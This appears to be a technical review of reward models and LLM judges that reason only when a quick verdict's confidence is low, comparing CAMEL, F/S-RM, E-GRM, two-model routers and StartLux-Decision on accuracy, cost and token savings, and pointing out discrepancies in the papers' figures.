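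Xu and colleagues ran the small model on four Nvidia A100s and called DeepSeek-R1 through a remote service that accepted 200 requests per minute. At the largest budget, judging uncertain comparisons took 16% longer than judging random ones on RewardBench, and 19% longer on RM-Bench. DeepSeek-R1 tends to write more reasoning for hard problems, and the gate selects for hard problems, so the average call takes longer.

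A fair comparison should therefore match time as well as calls. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1% of comparisons to the stronger judge took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. On RM-Bench, when the router sends 26.7% of comparisons, it beats random selection by 3.1 points for equal calls but by only about 1.8 points for equal time. These times also depend on the provider. At a limit of 200 requests per minute, the 5,270 calls in the largest RM-Bench budget take at least 26 minutes, however short the judge's reasoning is.

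### Choosing the two models

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, its weights don't fit in the memory of eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. A developer who hosts it must pay for the GPUs even when the gate sends it only 5% of comparisons. Calling a provider avoids this, but the system then depends on the provider's prices and limits. In Xu and colleagues' training runs, each batch of 1,536 comparisons produced between 92 and 276 judge requests, which used roughly half a minute to a minute and a half of their rate limit. They suggest adjusting the threshold as the system runs to stay within the limit. Whether a comparison gets a reasoned verdict or a quick one could then depend on how busy the system is.

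A judge much smaller than DeepSeek-R1 may be enough. Xu and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scores 74.4% with reasoning on RM-Bench's hard level, 4.5 points below DeepSeek-R1.

Improving the small model could help even more. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on far more data, averages 92.8% on RM-Bench, above DeepSeek-R1's 88.1%. If it were the small model, sending comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 would help only if the gate selected enough of the ones the small model gets wrong, and random routing would lower accuracy.

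A later system, described in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), pairs two much stronger models. It first sends each comparison to JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. If the higher probability, averaged over both orders, falls below a threshold, GPT-6 Astra judges the comparison instead. Li, Miao and colleagues fixed the thresholds before evaluating the system on the comparisons in this table.

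| Test set | JEV alone | Both models | GPT-6 alone | Share sent | Fee, relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o's answers (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| PPE, questions with checkable answers (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |

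The savings depend on how good the small model is. On RewardBench, using both models cost about a quarter as much as using GPT-6 alone and was slightly more accurate. On the answers written by Claude, matching GPT-6's accuracy meant sending it almost every comparison, so the savings were only 9%.

Li and colleagues also improved the random baseline by matching its cost instead of its number of calls, because some comparisons cost more to judge. In a retrospective test on 4,850 judgments, which included checks of factual accuracy as well as comparisons, the two models together scored 90.2% at a third of GPT-6's cost, while random routing at the same expected cost scored 89.0%.

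GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.1% on those judgments at half the fee of GPT-6, the most expensive judge, which scored 90.0%. Pairing GPT-5.6 Sol with JEV gave 91.2% for 17% of GPT-6's fee. Li and colleagues also replaced JEV with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and used the gap between its scores to decide which comparisons to send to the stronger judge. That pair beat GPT-6 by 2.8 points on RewardBench but fell 6.7 points short of it on JudgeBench, a failure that an average over both benchmarks would have hidden.

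Using two models also shortened the median wait in a live test on 510 comparisons, from 2.10 seconds with GPT-6 alone to 0.27 seconds. The slowest 5% of comparisons still took more than 4.26 seconds, almost as long as with GPT-6 alone, because those sent to GPT-6 had to go through both models. Grading students' work showed similar savings. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested pairs of small and large models from three families. The pairs cut costs by 49 to 81% and median waiting times by 61 to 82%, and their agreement with human graders stayed close to the large model's.

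Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation, Robust Noise Reduction*, score customer-service replies with a 4-billion-parameter model and call a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which takes about ten times as long, when the score falls outside a "trust interval". They describe this as saving the judge for ambiguous cases, but their formula keeps the small model's middle scores and sends the lowest and highest to the judge, unlike gates that send the middle ones. This can make sense if the small model's confident scores are unreliable. In one of their examples, the small model accepted a reply because it shared wording with the reference answer, although the reference was a question and the reply was a statement.

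### When both models make the same mistake

The gain over the small model depends only on the comparisons that the gate sends:

Gain = share sent × (judge's accuracy on those − small model's accuracy on those)

In Li and colleagues' retrospective test, the gate sent 23% of the judgments to GPT-6. GPT-6 was right on 75.0% of these and JEV on 67.7%, so overall accuracy rose by about 1.7 points. A judge that repeated all of JEV's mistakes would not have improved accuracy, no matter how well the gate identified those mistakes.

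How often two models make the same mistakes depends on the task. On JudgeBench, where each question has a known answer, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 comparisons that JEV got wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found far more overlap when models rated essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria. They gave three inexpensive reasoning judges the 84 graded-scale items on which JEV was most confidently wrong. The judges repeated JEV's answer in 96% of their verdicts, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated it almost as often.

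Because of this overlap, combining JEV with any of these judges could add little accuracy. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, no pair with an inexpensive judge beat the best single model by more than 2.7 points. But on seven of the nine test sets, a pair matched the best reasoning judge for less than half the cost.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Of the 72 confident errors for which several people had rated the text, 62 were cases where the raters disagreed with each other. The models may have agreed on a reasonable answer that differed from the averaged rating. A stronger judge can't reliably predict such labels because the uncertainty is aleatoric, so paying for one on these comparisons is unlikely to improve accuracy much.

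A model's confidence can also be useless for deciding which cases to send. Li and colleagues asked JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 to find false statements in general answers without any reference text. All three scored between 53 and 56%, near chance, yet their average stated confidence was above 90%. JEV's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so no threshold could have picked out the cases to send. Neither of the other two models would have judged those cases much better anyway.

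## Using one model: a quick verdict, then reasoning if confidence is low

CAMEL (Zhu et al., February 2026) and F/S-RM (Wu et al., March 2026) each use a single model that gives a quick verdict and reasons about the comparison only if its confidence is low. The drawback is that the same weights produce both verdicts, so reasoning can correct a mistake only if writing out the steps reveals something the model missed in one pass.

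### How CAMEL decides whether to reason

CAMEL's prompt contains the question, the two answers and five criteria in order of priority: safety, accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness and helpfulness. It asks for a verdict, then a reconsideration, then a final verdict. The process has four steps:

1. The model reads the prompt and gives a probability to each verdict token, A and B.
2. The gate computes the margin, c = |log P(A) − log P(B)|.
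3. If c is 5 or more, the first verdict stands and the model stops after one token.
4. If c is below 5, the model goes on to compare the answers in writing, which Zhu and colleagues call reflection. It then gives a final verdict, which replaces the first.

The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a threshold of 5 means odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1. Zhu and colleagues give the margins for three comparisons in which CAMEL's first verdict was wrong and its reasoning corrected it. The probabilities below assume that those of A and B add up to 1.

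| Comparison | Margin | Odds | Probability of the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a weapon in Minecraft | 0.13 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| Crystal defects | 1.62 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Smallest distance to a curve | 4.36 | 78 to 1 | 98.7% |
| CAMEL's threshold | 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

In the curve problem, the model assigned almost 99% probability to the wrong answer, but its margin was still below the threshold for skipping reasoning. Even with a threshold this high, CAMEL's margin exceeds it on two-thirds of RewardBench.

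The evidence for using the margin comes from models that had not yet been trained as judges. In Qwen3-14B, CAMEL's base model, accuracy rose with the margin on all three training datasets. Six other language models showed the same general pattern on those datasets and on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Zhu and colleagues did not run this check on JudgeBench. They found that CAMEL's margins shrank after training, so a developer should set the threshold using the trained model's margins.

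### Why training forces each first verdict in turn

Supervised learning first trains CAMEL to output the correct verdict token. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then gives a reward of +1 for a correct final verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This second stage trains the reasoning and the final verdict but treats the first verdict as part of the prompt.

That reward alone could teach the model to repeat its first verdict. Suppose that verdict is right on 90% of the training comparisons. A model that always repeated it, regardless of its reasoning, would get an average reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Reconsidering would increase the reward only if the final verdicts were right more than 90% of the time.

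Zhu and colleagues remove this shortcut with a method they call counterfactual prefix augmentation, which makes two copies of every training comparison. One copy begins with the verdict A and the other with B, regardless of what the model would have chosen. One of the two is always wrong, so repeating the first verdict earns an average of exactly zero. To do better, the model has to judge from the answers themselves.

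The model learns nothing from the copy that begins with the wrong verdict if every attempt repeats that verdict, because all the rewards are then −1 and all the advantages are zero. If one of eight attempts corrects the verdict, that attempt has a large advantage, about 2.65, and the others have about −0.38 each.

Forcing the verdicts also trains the model to give its first verdict no weight as evidence, although in actual use that verdict is right more often than not, even when the margin is below the threshold. This may not matter much, because the reasoning draws on the same text that produced the first verdict.

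The measured benefit of forcing the verdicts is small. A model trained without forced verdicts averaged 82.7% when it always reasoned, compared with 82.9% for CAMEL. CAMEL was 2.8 points better on RewardBench, 0.2 better on RM-Bench and 2.6 worse on JudgeBench.

The ablation also doesn't isolate the effect of the forced verdicts. The model trained without them also had a different prompt, which asked for a single verdict and no reasoning, so reinforcement learning rewarded its quick verdict directly. It made twice as many attempts per comparison, to match CAMEL's two copies. It never practiced reconsidering a verdict in training, yet it did almost as well as CAMEL when it reasoned at test time. Zhu and colleagues call the forced verdicts crucial, but these results don't support that. A better test would keep CAMEL's prompt and reward and let the model write its own first verdict.

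The simpler training might be better for a system with a gate. Its quick verdicts average 79.2%, 2.4 points above CAMEL's, and its reasoned verdicts are about as accurate. But rewarding the quick verdict directly could push the model's probabilities toward 0 and 1, which would make the margin a worse guide to when reasoning is needed. Zhu and colleagues report no results for that model with a gate.

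### What CAMEL's gate achieves

In the abstract of the conference version, Zhu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 82.9% for CAMEL, measured with the model reasoning about every comparison. At the gate's default threshold of 5, the average is 81.1%, which reduces CAMEL's lead over the best earlier model in their comparison from 3.2 points to 1.4. The gated version keeps about 70% of the accuracy gained by always reasoning rather than relying on the quick verdict alone.

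| Benchmark | Accuracy with the gate | Exit rate | Average tokens written | Tokens saved (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.4% | 67.3% | 298 | 59% |
| RM-Bench | 81.9% | 58.7% | 505 | 48% |
| JudgeBench | 69.1% | 33.9% | 1,114 | 31% |

The savings in the last column are estimates, because Zhu and colleagues don't state how many tokens CAMEL writes when it always reasons. They give token counts for a threshold of 7, where CAMEL reasons through 74 to 90% of the comparisons in each benchmark. The estimates assume that the remaining comparisons would need as many tokens as those with margins between 5 and 7. The comparisons CAMEL is most confident about probably need fewer, so the true savings are probably slightly smaller.

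CAMEL saves tokens only on comparisons where it stops after the quick verdict. When it does reflect, it uses about 910 tokens on RewardBench, 1,220 on RM-Bench and 1,690 on JudgeBench, calculated by dividing the average tokens per comparison by the share of comparisons that trigger reflection. Although Zhu and colleagues describe these reflections as brief, on the first two benchmarks they are as long as the judgments of RM-R1-DeepSeek-32B, which reasons every time.

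The exit rates and token counts come from an appendix whose accuracies for the same threshold differ from the main results: 94.2% on RewardBench, 84.9% on RM-Bench and 67.1% on JudgeBench. The difference is probably due to weighting. The quick-verdict accuracies implied by the appendix also differ from the main results in the same direction on every benchmark, which would happen if the appendix counted every comparison equally and the main results averaged over sections.

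Random selection is a useful baseline, as it was for the two-model router. If CAMEL reasoned about the same share of comparisons but chose them at random, its expected accuracy would be 91.3% on RewardBench, 78.7% on RM-Bench and 69.4% on JudgeBench. The gate beats these figures by 1.1 points on RewardBench and 3.2 points on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench it falls 0.3 points short, which is no real difference for about 620 comparisons. Reasoning also uses the most tokens per comparison on JudgeBench, so the margin seems to be least useful where good selection would save the most.

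### How F/S-RM learns its two verdicts

F/S-RM also starts with supervised training of the quick verdict. Wu and colleagues train the first token with two losses. If a is the probability of the correct verdict token and b is the probability of the other one, the losses are

Preference loss = −log σ(log a − log b) = −log(a / (a + b))

Action loss = −log(a + b)

The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with log probabilities in place of scores. It depends only on the ratio of a to b, so it can be low even when both verdicts have tiny probabilities and the model is likely to output some other token. The action loss prevents this by penalizing probability on any token except A and B.

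Suppose a is 0.72, b is 0.18 and other tokens share the remaining 0.10. The preference loss is 0.22, the action loss is 0.11 and their sum is 0.33. That sum is also −log 0.72, and the match is no coincidence:

−log(a / (a + b)) − log(a + b) = −log a

This is the standard loss for training a language model to output a given token. Wu and colleagues add the two losses with equal weight, so their supervised stage is ordinary training on the correct verdict token, as in CAMEL. Splitting the loss in two would matter only if the weights were unequal.

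Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to reason. Wu and colleagues append the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model writes a step-by-step analysis followed by A or B. The prompt allows the model to answer "tie" by itself if it can't decide immediately, but supervised training rewards only A and B as first tokens, and the action loss penalizes "tie" like any other word. In practice, the gate decides whether the model reasons and adds "tie" when it should.

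The model writes eight judgments of each comparison. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and a judgment in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of its verdict. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so 1 and 0 produce the same advantages as CAMEL's +1 and −1, and the format penalty is the only real difference in reward.

F/S-RM also has no first verdict to copy when it reasons, because its reasoning follows the word "tie", which favors neither answer. CAMEL reasons after writing a first verdict, which it might simply repeat, and it uses forced verdicts to address this problem. F/S-RM may still lean toward the answer it would have chosen in one pass, because it is reading the same prompt with the same weights.

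Wu and colleagues tested the effect of each training stage on the other kind of verdict.

| Stage added | Verdict tested | Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Quick | 4B | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Quick | 8B | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Supervised training | Reasoned | 4B | +0.7 | −0.5 | +14.3 |
| Supervised training | Reasoned | 8B | +4.3 | +4.8 | +1.7 |

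Learning to reason left the accuracy of the quick verdict almost unchanged, as a shared model requires. Learning to give quick verdicts before learning to reason improved the larger model's reasoned verdicts on every benchmark. For the smaller model, nearly all the benefit was on JudgeBench, where it often failed to reach a clear verdict without the supervised stage. Wu and colleagues compare the effect to distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A simpler explanation is that the two-stage model had more training, and they did not test a model given the same extra time in reinforcement learning.

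### F/S-RM's two measures of confidence

CAMEL's gate uses one number, and F/S-RM's uses two. Intuition confidence is the difference between the probabilities of the two verdicts:

Cᴵ = |P(A) − P(B)|

Token confidence measures how little probability the model gives to everything else. It takes the 20 most probable tokens other than A and B and averages their negative log probabilities:

Cᵀ = −(log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(t₂₀)) / 20

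A high Cᵀ means that the model assigns almost no probability to other words. Wu and colleagues set each threshold at the measure's average over the training comparisons that the model judged correctly. The thresholds for Cᴵ and Cᵀ are 0.642 and 15.108 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 0.641 and 14.224 for the smaller model.

Intuition confidence is closely related to CAMEL's margin c:

Cᴵ = (P(A) + P(B)) · tanh(c / 2)

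If the two verdicts share all the probability, Cᴵ and c rank comparisons in the same order. A threshold of 0.642 then corresponds to a margin of 1.52, or odds of 4.6 to 1, far below CAMEL's 148 to 1. The two models spread their probabilities differently, so a threshold can't simply be copied from one model to another, and the lower odds don't make F/S-RM's gate less cautious in practice. Used alone, the 0.642 threshold saves 58% of the larger model's tokens on RewardBench, about the same as the estimate for CAMEL.

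The formula also shows that Cᴵ already falls when some probability goes to other tokens, whereas CAMEL's margin is unaffected. Token confidence (Cᵀ) mainly adds sensitivity to very small shifts of this kind. A Cᵀ of 15.108 means that a typical token among the 20 has a probability of about 0.3 in a million. Because Cᵀ averages logarithms, raising one token's probability to 5% lowers Cᵀ by only about 0.6.

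### The printed rule and the rule that fits the results

In Wu and colleagues' published formula, F/S-RM reasons only when both measures are below their thresholds, but their results point to a different rule. They compare a gate that uses both measures with gates that use only one. The percentages below are the share of tokens each gate saves compared with always reasoning.

| Model and benchmark | Cᴵ alone | Cᵀ alone | Combined |
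|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, RewardBench | 57.7% | 42.9% | 39.1% |
| 8B, RM-Bench | 36.5% | 41.0% | 22.3% |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 28.8% | 14.5% | 6.2% |
| 4B, RewardBench | 56.9% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| 4B, RM-Bench | 40.1% | 24.1% | 19.9% |
| 4B, JudgeBench | 29.2% | 7.2% | 6.5% |

Under the printed rule, one high measure is enough to stop. The combined gate would therefore stop on every comparison where either single gate stops, and save at least as many tokens as the better of the two. For the larger model on JudgeBench, that would be at least 28.8%, but the reported saving is 6.2%. The combined gate saves less than either single gate in all six cases.

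This pattern would occur if the model stopped when both measures were high and reasoned otherwise. Different thresholds for the single gates could also produce it, but Wu and colleagues don't indicate that they changed the thresholds.

A developer who implemented the printed formula would therefore probably get a different system from the one in the results. If the three gates used the same thresholds and the same reasoned verdicts, the performance of the developer's system can be calculated from the same ablation. The savings of a gate that stops when either measure is high equal the sum of the two single gates' savings minus the combined gate's savings, because the sum double-counts comparisons on which both measures are high. Changes in accuracy can be calculated the same way.

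| 8-billion-parameter F/S-RM | Average accuracy | Average tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Always reasons | 84.2% | None |
| Stops only if both measures are high | 84.3% | 22.5% |
| Stops if Cᴵ is high | 84.1% | 41.0% |
| Stops if either measure is high, as printed | 83.1% (derived) | 51% (derived) |

The gate that uses Cᴵ alone saves almost twice as many tokens as the combined gate and loses about a quarter of a point in accuracy. With the smaller model, it saves 42.1% of tokens instead of 19.2% and loses 0.1 points. Most developers would probably prefer the Cᴵ gate, although Wu and colleagues conclude that the combined gate offers the best balance.

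The combined gate makes the model reason more often, but so would a higher threshold on Cᴵ alone. A fair test of whether Cᵀ adds useful information would raise the threshold on the Cᴵ-only gate until both gates saved the same number of tokens, then compare their accuracy.

### One comparison through both systems

An invented example shows how the gates work. A user asks for the final price of an $80 jacket after a 15% discount and then 8% sales tax. Answer A gives $73.44 in one line. Answer B, in a neat list, subtracts 8 from 15 and takes 7% off the price to get $74.40. Answer A is right, but suppose both models, in one pass, assign a probability of 0.10 to answer A and 0.88 to answer B. The remaining 0.02 goes to the word "tie", and the next 19 tokens have an average negative log probability of 14.8.

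CAMEL's first verdict is B. The margin is log(0.88 / 0.10), or 2.17, which is below the threshold of 5, so the model goes on to write its reasoning after that verdict. It calculates that $80 less 15% is $68 and that 8% tax brings the price to $73.44, then concludes that answer B is wrong because it combines the two percentages. The final verdict is A.

F/S-RM also favors B at first. Its Cᴵ is 0.88 − 0.10 = 0.78, above the threshold of 0.642. Its Cᵀ is (3.91 + 19 × 14.8) / 20, or about 14.3, below the threshold of 15.108. Because only Cᴵ is above its threshold, the two rules lead to different answers. With the printed rule, the model stops and returns B, which is wrong. If the gate follows the rule that fits the results, it adds "tie" to the prompt, and the model does the same calculation and chooses A.

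If the probabilities were instead 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, with a Cᵀ of 16, F/S-RM would stop immediately under either rule. CAMEL's margin would be only 4.6, so it would still reason, writing perhaps a thousand tokens to confirm a correct verdict.

### F/S-RM's accuracy, savings and running times

With its combined gate, the 8-billion-parameter F/S-RM is about as accurate as when it always reasons.

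| Benchmark | Accuracy with the gate | Exit rate | Tokens saved | Time with the gate | Time if it always reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.0% | 44.3% | 39.1% | 11.9 s | 21.2 s |
| RM-Bench | 87.9% | 35.4% | 22.3% | 16.3 s | 25.1 s |
| JudgeBench | 73.0% | 9.7% | 6.2% | 29.0 s | 32.1 s |

The smaller model scores 90.5%, 84.5% and 69.3% on the same benchmarks and saves 31.2%, 19.9% and 6.5% of its tokens. The 20.8% saving in Wu and colleagues' abstract is the average over both models and all three benchmarks.

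On JudgeBench, the larger model scored 0.57 points higher with the gate than when it always reasoned. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that quick and reasoned verdicts complement each other, but the difference is four judgments out of 700. They also say the smaller model improved by 0.43 points there, but in their results table its score fell by 0.14 points, or one judgment.

The running times fell by 44.0%, 35.2% and 9.5%, more than the number of tokens did. This is odd, since the model spends nearly all its time writing tokens. The time savings almost exactly match the exit rates instead. On RewardBench, multiplying the average reasoning time by the share of comparisons that go on to reasoning, then adding the time for the quick verdicts, gives 11.85 seconds, and the reported time is 11.855.

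That calculation wrongly assumes that the comparisons that exit early would have needed as much reasoning as the others. On RM-Bench, for example, 35.4% of comparisons exit early, but this saves only 22.3% of tokens. If the reported times are estimates based on averages, the actual time savings are probably closer to the token savings.

### Reusing the prompt

A two-model router processes the comparison twice, once with each model. A single model can store the results of its first pass in a key-value cache and reuse them when it reasons. When F/S-RM's gate triggers reasoning, the only new word in the prompt is "tie", so on RM-Bench the model reuses 1,005 of 1,006 prompt tokens. CAMEL can also reuse its cache, because its reasoning follows its first verdict in the same output.

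When F/S-RM judges one comparison at a time, reuse makes the first word of its reasoning appear 59 milliseconds sooner, which is hard to notice in a judgment that takes about 25 seconds. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute most of the time saved to early exits.

Reusing the stored results of the first reading could matter more on a busy server, where batching makes cost depend more on the number of operations. With a 1,000-token prompt and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a model that read the prompt twice would process 3,000 tokens instead of 2,000, so reuse saves a third of the operations. The server has to keep the results in memory until the gate's decision, but only briefly, because the decision comes immediately after the first reading.

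### Which comparisons the gate spends its tokens on

Wu and colleagues say that F/S-RM's gate is sensitive to difficulty and gives quick verdicts more often in clearer cases. The savings by benchmark section only partly support this.

| Section | Tokens saved, 8B | Tokens saved, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 36.5% | 53.5% |
| RewardBench: harder chat | 34.2% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench: safety | 38.8% | 76.1% |
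| RewardBench: mathematics and code | 46.1% | 11.8% |
| RM-Bench: chat | 32.1% | 34.0% |
| RM-Bench: safety | 54.2% | 80.8% |
| RM-Bench: mathematics | 13.7% | 4.7% |
| RM-Bench: code | 21.4% | 0.9% |
| JudgeBench: knowledge | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| JudgeBench: reasoning puzzles | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| JudgeBench: mathematics | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| JudgeBench: coding | 22.5% | 0.5% |

The smaller model behaves much as Wu and colleagues describe on RewardBench and RM-Bench. It gives most safety comparisons a quick verdict and reasons about nearly all the code. The larger model saves more reasoning on RewardBench's mathematics and code than on its chat sections, perhaps because the formatting of the mathematics answers shows which one is preferred.

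Low confidence doesn't always mean that reasoning will help. The larger model used reasoning on 97% of the comparisons in JudgeBench's knowledge section, although reasoning doesn't make it more accurate there. In the coding section, it gave quick verdicts on 29% of the comparisons without losing any accuracy overall. The gate is therefore better at avoiding harmful quick verdicts than at avoiding useless reasoning. To avoid both, a gate would have to predict whether reasoning will correct a wrong verdict, and neither measure of confidence was designed to do that.

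### Choosing between the two designs

| | CAMEL | F/S-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 or 8 billion parameters |
| Training of the quick verdict | Supervised, on the correct verdict token | The same loss, written as two parts |
| What comes just before the reasoning | The model's first verdict | The word "tie" |
| Protection against repeating the first verdict | Training with each verdict forced in turn | No written verdict to repeat |
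| Reward in reinforcement learning | +1 if correct, −1 if wrong | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong, −1 for the wrong format |
| When the quick verdict stands | The margin is at least 5 | Apparently, when both confidence measures are high |
| Average accuracy with the gate | 81.1% | 84.3% (8B), 81.4% (4B) |
| Average tokens saved | About 46% (estimate) | 22.5% (8B), 19.2% (4B) |

F/S-RM appears to have been tested on less of RM-Bench and JudgeBench than CAMEL was, so the accuracies don't establish that it is better. The savings also depend on the thresholds, and F/S-RM with Cᴵ alone would save nearly as much as CAMEL.

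The most important difference between F/S-RM and CAMEL is how each begins its reasoning. F/S-RM's method takes less compute to train because it needs one copy of each comparison instead of two, and CAMEL's ablation gives little reason to think the second copy is worth the extra compute. For the gate, CAMEL's single margin is simpler because it needs only the probabilities of two tokens, and F/S-RM's results show that a gate based on those two probabilities loses very little accuracy. A developer could start with the simpler half of each design, F/S-RM's training and a gate on the margin, though neither paper tests that combination with CAMEL's stricter threshold.

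## Other ways to combine scoring and reasoning

CAMEL and F/S-RM both measure confidence from the probabilities of the first token, and when they reason, the reasoned verdict replaces the quick one. A judge can also average its quick and reasoned verdicts, learn during training when to reason, or measure its confidence by answering several times. Some hybrids have no gate and either write a critique before every score or use a slow judge's verdicts to train a fast scalar model.

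### Reasoning when short answers disagree

In *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), Xue, Wang and colleagues present E-GRM (Efficient Generative Reward Model), which comes in versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It works in four steps:

1. The model gives five short answers under different sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens.
2. The gate finds the most common answer and the share of the five that agree with it.
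3. If the share is at least 80%, or four out of five, that answer stands.
4. Otherwise the model writes several reasoned answers, and a small scorer picks the best.

When the only possible answers are A and B, at least three of the five answers always agree, so the model reasons only after a three-to-two split. If it chooses A with probability p each time, the chance of such a split is 10p²(1 − p)².

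| Probability of the favored verdict | Chance that the model reasons |
|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 44.1% |
| 90% | 8.1% |
| 98.7% | 0.2% |

A model with no preference would therefore skip reasoning 37.5% of the time by chance. The last row shows CAMEL's confidence in its wrong first verdict on the distance problem. CAMEL's gate caught that mistake because it uses the probability directly and can require it to exceed 99%, but five samples would almost always have agreed on the wrong answer.

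E-GRM's scorer rates each reasoned answer from 0 to 1. Training penalizes the scorer when its rating is far from a reference rating and when it rates the better of two answers less than 0.2 above the worse one. On MATH, where the model apparently solved problems instead of judging answers, E-GRM reached 78.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 75.2% without the gate and to 72.8% when a majority vote replaced the scorer. The scorer therefore contributed more than the gate, and a developer could add such a scorer to a judge that always reasons.

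Xue and colleagues say that the gate lets 58% of MATH problems skip reasoning, which cuts the average time by 62% and the number of operations by 49%. In their ablation table, time falls by only 39%, from 3.6 to 2.2 seconds, and operations fall by only 34%, from 23.7 to 15.7 trillion. The 49% may be the increase in operations when the gate is removed, from 15.7 to 23.4 trillion, rather than the saving from using it. Skipping reasoning on 58% of problems could also save 62% of the time only if those problems took longer than average to reason about, but they are supposed to be the easy ones.

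Other details conflict too. The paper variously describes the 78.4% as the result of a 14-billion-parameter model on MATH, a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH and a test on 500 mixed problems. The appendix also describes a different gate, in which the model answers once and reasons further only if that answer already contains reasoning. In that version, the five short answers would serve only to sort the training examples, from which the model would learn when to reason.

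On reward-model benchmarks, E-GRM is about as accurate as RM-R1, which always reasons. The RM-R1 scores below are for the versions built on ordinary Qwen models and come from *Think Twice* (2025), the paper on the branch-and-rethink model.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-GRM 14B | 88.4% | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| RM-R1 14B | 88.2% | 76.1% | 69.2% |
| E-GRM 32B | 91.5% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
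| RM-R1 32B | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |

On RewardBench and RM-Bench, the two differ by at most 0.3 points. Matching RM-R1 with much less reasoning would be a good result, but Xue and colleagues leave RM-R1 out of their tables and report compute use only for MATH and the 500 mixed problems.

Agreement between samples is worth using when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, or when the answer is a number or phrase that spans several tokens. If the judge outputs A or B and the probabilities of both are available, the margin between them gives the same information more precisely in one pass.

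### Blending quick and reasoned probabilities

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a general decision model of the same name. The model takes a description of a situation and a question with fixed options, such as "approve", "deny" and "escalate", and gives each option a probability. Its training data covers many kinds of decision, including preferences between answers.

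The version that can reason, AutoThink, first gives its probabilities in one pass. If the highest is at least 0.9, they stand. Otherwise, the model reads the prompt again, writes up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and gives new probabilities. The result is a weighted average:

Final probability = 0.25 × quick probability + 0.75 × reasoned probability

In one example, a company policy requires human review of any request to export data under a legal hold, unless the export contains fewer than 100 records. The request is for eight records. In one pass, the 27-billion-parameter model gave "escalate" a probability of 0.567 and "approve" 0.408. After 159 tokens of reasoning, in which it found the exemption, it gave "approve" 0.995. The final probability was a weighted average of the two values for "approve", 0.25 × 0.408 + 0.75 × 0.995, or about 0.85.

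The weights determine how easily reasoning can overturn a quick verdict. Suppose there are two options and the quick verdict assigns the wrong one a probability just under 0.9. With the 0.75 weight on reasoning, the right option wins if its reasoned probability is above about 0.63. With equal weights, that probability would need to be about 0.9.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the model on DecisionPivot, their own benchmark of 7,800 decisions whose answers a program can verify. The 27-billion-parameter model decided 39% of them without reasoning, with 96% accuracy. On the rest, reasoning raised accuracy from 57% to 93%. It corrected 1,783 errors and introduced 94, or about 19 corrections for every new error, compared with about three for the larger F/S-RM on RM-Bench. But DecisionPivot tasks, such as filtering records and checking schedules, include all the information needed to answer them,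 which is often not true of comparisons between two chat answers.

Most DecisionPivot items come in pairs that differ in one detail that changes the answer. When a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, AutoThink scored 86.9%, but 48.0% when it was not allowed to reason. Instant, a separate version trained only for quick decisions, scored 75.4%. Much of the apparent gain from reasoning therefore makes up for AutoThink's weaker quick verdicts, as it did for CAMEL on RM-Bench.

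A dedicated quick model can do better partly because it never has to generate text. Language models normally let each token draw only on earlier ones, so they process the description of a case without taking account of the question that follows it. Instant removes this restriction in some layers, which raised scores on a broader set of benchmarks by up to 2.4 points at four of five model sizes. AutoThink keeps the restriction because it has to generate text. On DecisionPivot, Instant scored higher than AutoThink at applying policies (100% against 86%) and resolving dependencies (100% against 85%). AutoThink scored higher at filtering records (84% against 46%) and ordering cases by urgency (84% against 36%).

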